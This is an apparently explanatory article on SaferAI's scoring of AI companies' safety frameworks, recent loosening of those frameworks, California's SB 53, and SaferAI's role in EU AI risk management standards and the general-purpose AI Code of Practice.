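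Google DeepMind loosened its wording too. In version 2.0 of its framework, it promised that the argument for a model's safety "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0, the argument "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 refers to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

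OpenAI dropped its safety drills and its search for "unknown unknowns", both of which SaferAI had praised in 2024. It also added a clause that lets it consider competitors' safeguards when judging its own. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies six companies that indicate they consider risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. GovAI thinks it is often appropriate to ask how much risk a model adds. But when competitors are the baseline, one company's lower standards give the other five a reason to lower theirs.

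Some of these changes may reflect learning, and a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues therefore don't accuse the companies of backsliding, which seems fair for any single edit. xAI's removal of its thresholds is harder to excuse, because the company had already released a model that crossed some of them.

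### How much the scores can bear

The companies' most natural objection is that SaferAI grades their documents rather than their conduct. Google DeepMind said roughly this in July 2025, when it complained that the ratings left out some of its safety efforts. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that breaks its commitments. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a report on the model. The researchers reply that their criteria cover things companies ought to state publicly, so a low score means that the policy, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That is a good reason to grade the documents, but not to treat the results as a ranking of how safe the companies are.

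A developer could also score well for a bad commitment. It could define capability thresholds but set them too high to catch anything, or hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. SaferAI concedes that its method can't detect this. Amazon has the best score for measures to keep models from being stolen, 74%, partly because it spends nearly three pages on them and names its encryption standards. xAI got zero for stating that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon has told the public more, but readers can't tell from the scores whose models are harder to steal.

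The scoring is subjective, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. This should make the scores consistent across companies, but it doesn't measure how often people scoring independently would agree. The paper also scores G42's internal audit commitment at 10%, 25% and 50% in different places. Publishing the reasons for every score is the best protection against such errors, because readers can correct them.

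Small differences in rank, such as Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI or Meta's over Google DeepMind, therefore mean little. The broad pattern is much more reliable. No plausible rescoring would turn a median of 18% into a good mark, and it takes little judgement to see that a policy contains no probability.

G42's third place needs more caution because SaferAI helped write the framework it was grading, as the paper discloses several times. Even if the scorers were fair, people who knew what SaferAI looks for had helped draft the text, so a low score would have been surprising. Leaving G42 out wouldn't change the median, but it would lower the peer ceiling. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee, while the next best score was Meta's 25%, and that difference alone raises the ceiling by about one point.

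Two other scorecards rank Google DeepMind above Meta, which narrowly led it in Stelling and colleagues' study. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. Both projects consider more than safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to its firmer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. All three scorecards can be right about what they measure, but someone choosing whose model to trust should probably give more weight to the two broader ones.

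The institute used SaferAI's criteria in part of its work, so its results aren't fully independent of SaferAI's. This makes the agreement between the two organisations, which Semafor noted in July 2025 had reached similar conclusions on the same day, weaker evidence than it seems.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that vague language may be sensible. A company that doesn't know which safeguards will work in two years has reason not to promise particular ones, since it could choose wrongly. Stelling and colleagues reply that flexibility is useful if a safety framework is a working document that helps a company learn, but that if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to it, they need to be able to tell when the company has broken it. The current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn. SaferAI mostly scores them on whether outsiders can hold companies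 to them, so a company that wants only a working document will score badly by design.

### Anthropic's new policy and California's law

Anthropic scored highest, but its scores are already out of date. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues cite as an example of how to change a policy openly.

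If Anthropic's score for pausing fell from 50% to zero and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop by about 1.6 points out of 100, putting it just behind OpenAI. Other changes in version 3 could raise or lower the total. But it is strange that a company can abandon the central promise of the original responsible scaling policies and lose so few points.

The Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also reports that leading developers are moving away from earlier commitments. Anthropic still has the highest overall grade, while OpenAI now leads on risk assessment. Meta has risen from sixth to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Mistral, one of the signatories for which SaferAI had nothing to grade, ranks last.

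The wording of these documents has started to matter in law. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Regulators can therefore punish broken promises, which SaferAI's method can't detect, but companies also have a reason to promise less, since "may" is much harder to violate than "will". Stelling and colleagues regard legal exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide, but a law that only holds companies to their own frameworks can't by itself make those frameworks demanding.

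A company can also have more than one document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If regulators enforce the newer document, the public can't tell from a good score on the older one how much of it is binding.

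## SaferAI's part in European and international standards

California's law holds companies to their own promises. European law also relies on documents that companies write with others: technical standards for AI systems in sensitive uses, and a code of practice for general-purpose models. SaferAI has a formal role in writing one of the standards, but its influence on the code is harder to trace.

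### How a harmonised standard is made

The EU's AI Act sets out what high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure, must achieve, and leaves the engineering detail to standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But if a company follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal), courts and regulators presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the Commission, the burden of proof then falls on the authorities.

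Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) describe how a European standard is made. The Commission first sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, listing the parts of the law to cover and a delivery date. Experts then write a draft in the two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Most of them join through their country's standards body. Once they agree on a complete draft, it goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies comment and vote. The experts revise the text, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission checks it against the law before citing it.

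JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), says in *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* that the committee has about 200 experts from some 25 countries. CEN and CENELEC don't pay these experts, who aren't allowed to reveal their discussions or working drafts. Hallensleben says the difficulties include "standardising at the frontier of research" and attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through the standards.

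The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted a package of measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard with a positive enquiry result would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

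Normally, a country can still vote no at the end if the experts reject its objections. Skipping the vote removes that chance, and a flaw that reviewers have already pointed out can stay in the published text until someone revises it.

The enquiry still matters. The first of these standards to reach it, on quality management, failed in January 2026. Too few countries voted for it, both by number and by population, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a bulletin for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat. CEN and CENELEC still published the standard by the end of July, according to their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

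### SaferAI's roles

Most of SaferAI's documented standards work involves James Gealy, its standardisation lead, who spent fifteen years testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus. The AI Standards Hub profile lists Gealy as co-project leader of the European standard on AI risk management, known in draft as prEN 18228. Gealy also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international specification on benchmarking and red teaming advanced language models.

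According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), Gealy is also leading a preliminary ISO/IEC project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, and has contributed to the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD runs that framework, in which AI developers voluntarily report how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023.

The benchmarking specification is probably the most relevant of these to frontier models, because the 2025 framework's key risk indicators depend on benchmarks. Two companies can get different scores from the same model if they give it different tools or a different number of attempts. A common method could make a threshold such as 60% on Cybench mean the same thing at both companies, although it wouldn't determine where the threshold should be set.

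It is hard to say how much SaferAI has shaped the European standard, because the drafting is confidential and outsiders can't tell which clauses came from SaferAI. A project leader can steer a draft but needs the other experts to agree to it, and in late 2025 the group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). SaferAI's representatives attended the November plenary that year as members of national delegations.

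SaferAI may have more influence than its size suggests. Commission officials told the same plenary that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, so a small non-profit that can supply an experienced engineer is useful to a standards committee. But the public has little way of checking how non-profits, large technology companies or anyone else use such influence. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up this wider problem in November 2026.

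### The draft risk management standard

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft standard prEN 18228 to enquiry on 7 May 2026. Finland's standards body took comments until July (SFS, 2026), while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the German deadline. The result of the enquiry doesn't appear to be public yet.

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page, which reproduces the opening of the draft, gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. That would still be in time for the law, but only because the EU has postponed the rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Each date is at least a year later than the original one. The late standards were one of the reasons for the change, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers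 updated in October 2026.

The draft follows the usual risk management cycle. A provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, looks for hazards, estimates the risks and reduces them. The provider then has to check whether the risk that remains, called residual risk, meets the criteria, both for each risk individually and overall. A system could therefore fail even if each risk looked acceptable separately.

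Providers must make their criteria objective, but the European draft doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. The 2025 framework also leaves the level to the developer until a regulator sets one, but it calls for a tolerance with a numerical probability. The European draft defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and doesn't require severity to be a number. A provider could presumably comply with categories such as "serious" and "unlikely" if it justified them well. SaferAI has criticised developers for using only descriptions like these.

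There are good reasons not to put one number in a standard that covers so many products. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a limit on lead in parts per million because they have long experience with the same kinds of food. High-risk AI is much more varied and has no such history. This explains why the committee didn't choose a level, but a provider that knows its own product could still state one.

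Some of the harms are also hard to express as a tolerance. The draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it distinguishes rights that the law can limit from absolute rights, which nobody may ever infringe. A company would have trouble justifying an acceptable annual chance of violating an absolute right. SaferAI's examples don't raise this problem because they concern deaths and economic damage.

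The group also set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks so it could finish sooner. It planned to take them up again in 2026, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. The draft does have a non-binding annex with examples of hazards, but a fuller catalogue would have helped address SaferAI's complaint that developers choose which risks to test for.

### The Code of Practice

prEN 18228 mostly concerns companies that sell finished AI systems. If a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, it can use the standard for the tool, but the model's developer has separate obligations and can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that it meets them.

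| | prEN 18228 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems in high-risk uses | General-purpose AI models |
| Who decides on the text | National standards bodies | The EU's AI Office |
| Legal effect | Presumption of compliance, once cited | A way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Status in late 2026 | Draft | In use |

As of October 2026, the European Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. SaferAI's most prominent role in standards is therefore on a document that doesn't directly govern the models the organization worries about most.

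Campos went through the Code's safety chapter in an August 2025 talk. The chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed by then, but Meta had not.

A developer begins by identifying risks. It must consider four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how harm could happen. Campos gave the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the material in its prompt. This ability appeared unexpectedly in language models and created new ways to misuse them.

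The developer then analyses each risk by gathering information that doesn't depend on the model, testing the model, working out how the harm would occur, estimating the risk, and continuing to monitor after release. The estimate can be a range, such as Campos's example of a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses the model to kill more than a thousand people.

Next, the developer compares the result with measurable thresholds. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Campos noted that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed temporary safeguards when the permanent ones weren't ready, and he read the Code as ruling this out. That reading matters more now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

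The Code mostly sets goals for safeguards and leaves the methods to the developer. One goal is to stop everyone except states, including the company's own staff, from stealing the model. Developers send the AI Office a report on each model that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and includes a small random sample of test inputs and outputs. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if someone has used the model to break into critical infrastructure.

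Campos expected the largest changes in governance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In Campos's account, a committee focuses on risk, an executive is responsible for each risk, someone runs the risk management process, and internal auditors check that it works. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. Most of this closely matches the governance section of the 2025 framework, and the Commission's report also relates it to practice in other safety-critical industries.

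Campos said the Code had largely improved on SaferAI's own framework. The Code also has more force, because a regulator receives the reports and can ask questions. However, it only partly meets SaferAI's main demand. Developers have to estimate risk, but Campos described numerical risk thresholds as something the Code allows. A developer could therefore report a 1% to 10% chance of disaster without having said what probability would be too high. Campos also doubted that the public would see the estimates.

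Campos's main regret was the removal of whistleblower protection, which was in the first three drafts of the Code but not in the fourth and final one. Campos called the removal one of the Code's biggest failures and suspected that companies had lobbied for it, but wasn't sure. Campos didn't think the EU's separate whistleblower law filled the gap. The Code's section on risk culture encourages companies to let staff speak up, but Campos found it much weaker than the original text and hard to enforce.

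In the talk, Campos credited nine expert chairs, none from SaferAI, and named METR and the research organisation RAND among the participants, but didn't claim that SaferAI had helped to write the Code. The Code resembles the 2025 framework in many places, but this is weak evidence of influence because both draw on the same risk management tradition.

### Whether companies met the commitments by mid-2026

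Campos's rough guess was that by mid-2026 the AI Office would require companies to fulfill about 75% of the Code's commitments, perhaps more. Campos doubted that the security goal would be ready in time.

There appears to be no public count to compare it with. The Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so companies faced no financial penalty during the period Campos was describing. The Commission published its report on how to interpret the governance duties only in late October, and described the allocation of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification. Most companies seem unlikely to have fully met a duty that the Commission was still explaining.

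The Commission has since begun enforcement, at least by questioning developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, how these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards. An open letter described in the same issue points out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Without that capacity, even a published compliance figure would be hard to trust.

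### How well standards fit frontier AI

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including one for medical devices. Its authors aren't neutral about standards, since three of the 23, including Gealy and Campos, work at SaferAI, and Marta Ziosi was one of the Code's chairs. Even so, they found serious gaps in both the frameworks and the standards.

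The biggest problem with the standards is that they usually start from a product's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unclear how the developer of such a model should define the context. They suggest starting with uses the developer can observe, such as its own internal use, and learning about outside uses through contracts and monitoring. This would help with common uses, but monitoring may not detect a rare attacker until it is too late.

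Standards also take a long time to write and revise. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC reviews its own every three to twelve. If prEN 18228 comes out in March 2027, nearly four years will have passed since the Commission's request, whereas the Code took ten months to write.

The two European documents also seem to treat new research differently. Under prEN 18228, providers should consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", defined as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. That is sensible for products with a long history, but many methods for managing frontier AI risk are still experimental, including SaferAI's own quantitative models. Campos expected the AI Office to keep updating what counts as state of the art under the Code, and thought the office could ask companies to adopt a good new method within eight to twelve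 months.

Developers have also introduced useful practices that the standards lack. Some run early tests that need few resources, then do a fuller assessment if a model shows signs of a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind tries to give its models extra tools during tests, so that the results reflect what users could build. Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk management standards rarely address testing by outsiders and don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents.

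Other practices conflict with established methods. Ziosi and colleagues found two problems that SaferAI had already criticised. Developers usually begin with a fixed list of risks, and they seldom link their thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm. Without that link, outsiders can't tell whether a tier represents the same amount of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. Tying each threshold to a risk tolerance, as the 2025 framework does, would make the tiers comparable.

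The conflict over baselines is harder to resolve. OpenAI explicitly considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's wording implies something similar. A standard that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm draws attention to total risk. That would help counter the "risk creep" the Frontier Model Forum describes, but a company can't fix the total alone, so marginal risk may be the only part it can reasonably be held responsible for.

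The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include a company's commercial objectives, so a developer could follow it carefully and still concentrate on threats to its own business. The medical device standard and the European draft, prEN 18228, define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and prEN 18228 explicitly excludes risks to the organisation itself. What a developer learns from other industries, as SaferAI advises, therefore depends on which standard it chooses, and the ones based on product safety are closer to what SaferAI wants.

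Standards specify process in more detail than technique. ISO 31000 doesn't prescribe methods of analysis. More detailed standards cover fault trees and similar tools, but Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored how well these work for frontier AI, so a developer could document every step properly and still estimate risk poorly.

Gealy's specification on benchmarking and red teaming could fill part of this gap, but it will have to account for tests going out of date quickly, as Cybench did. A specification that explains how to choose, run and retire benchmarks should last much longer than one that names specific benchmarks.
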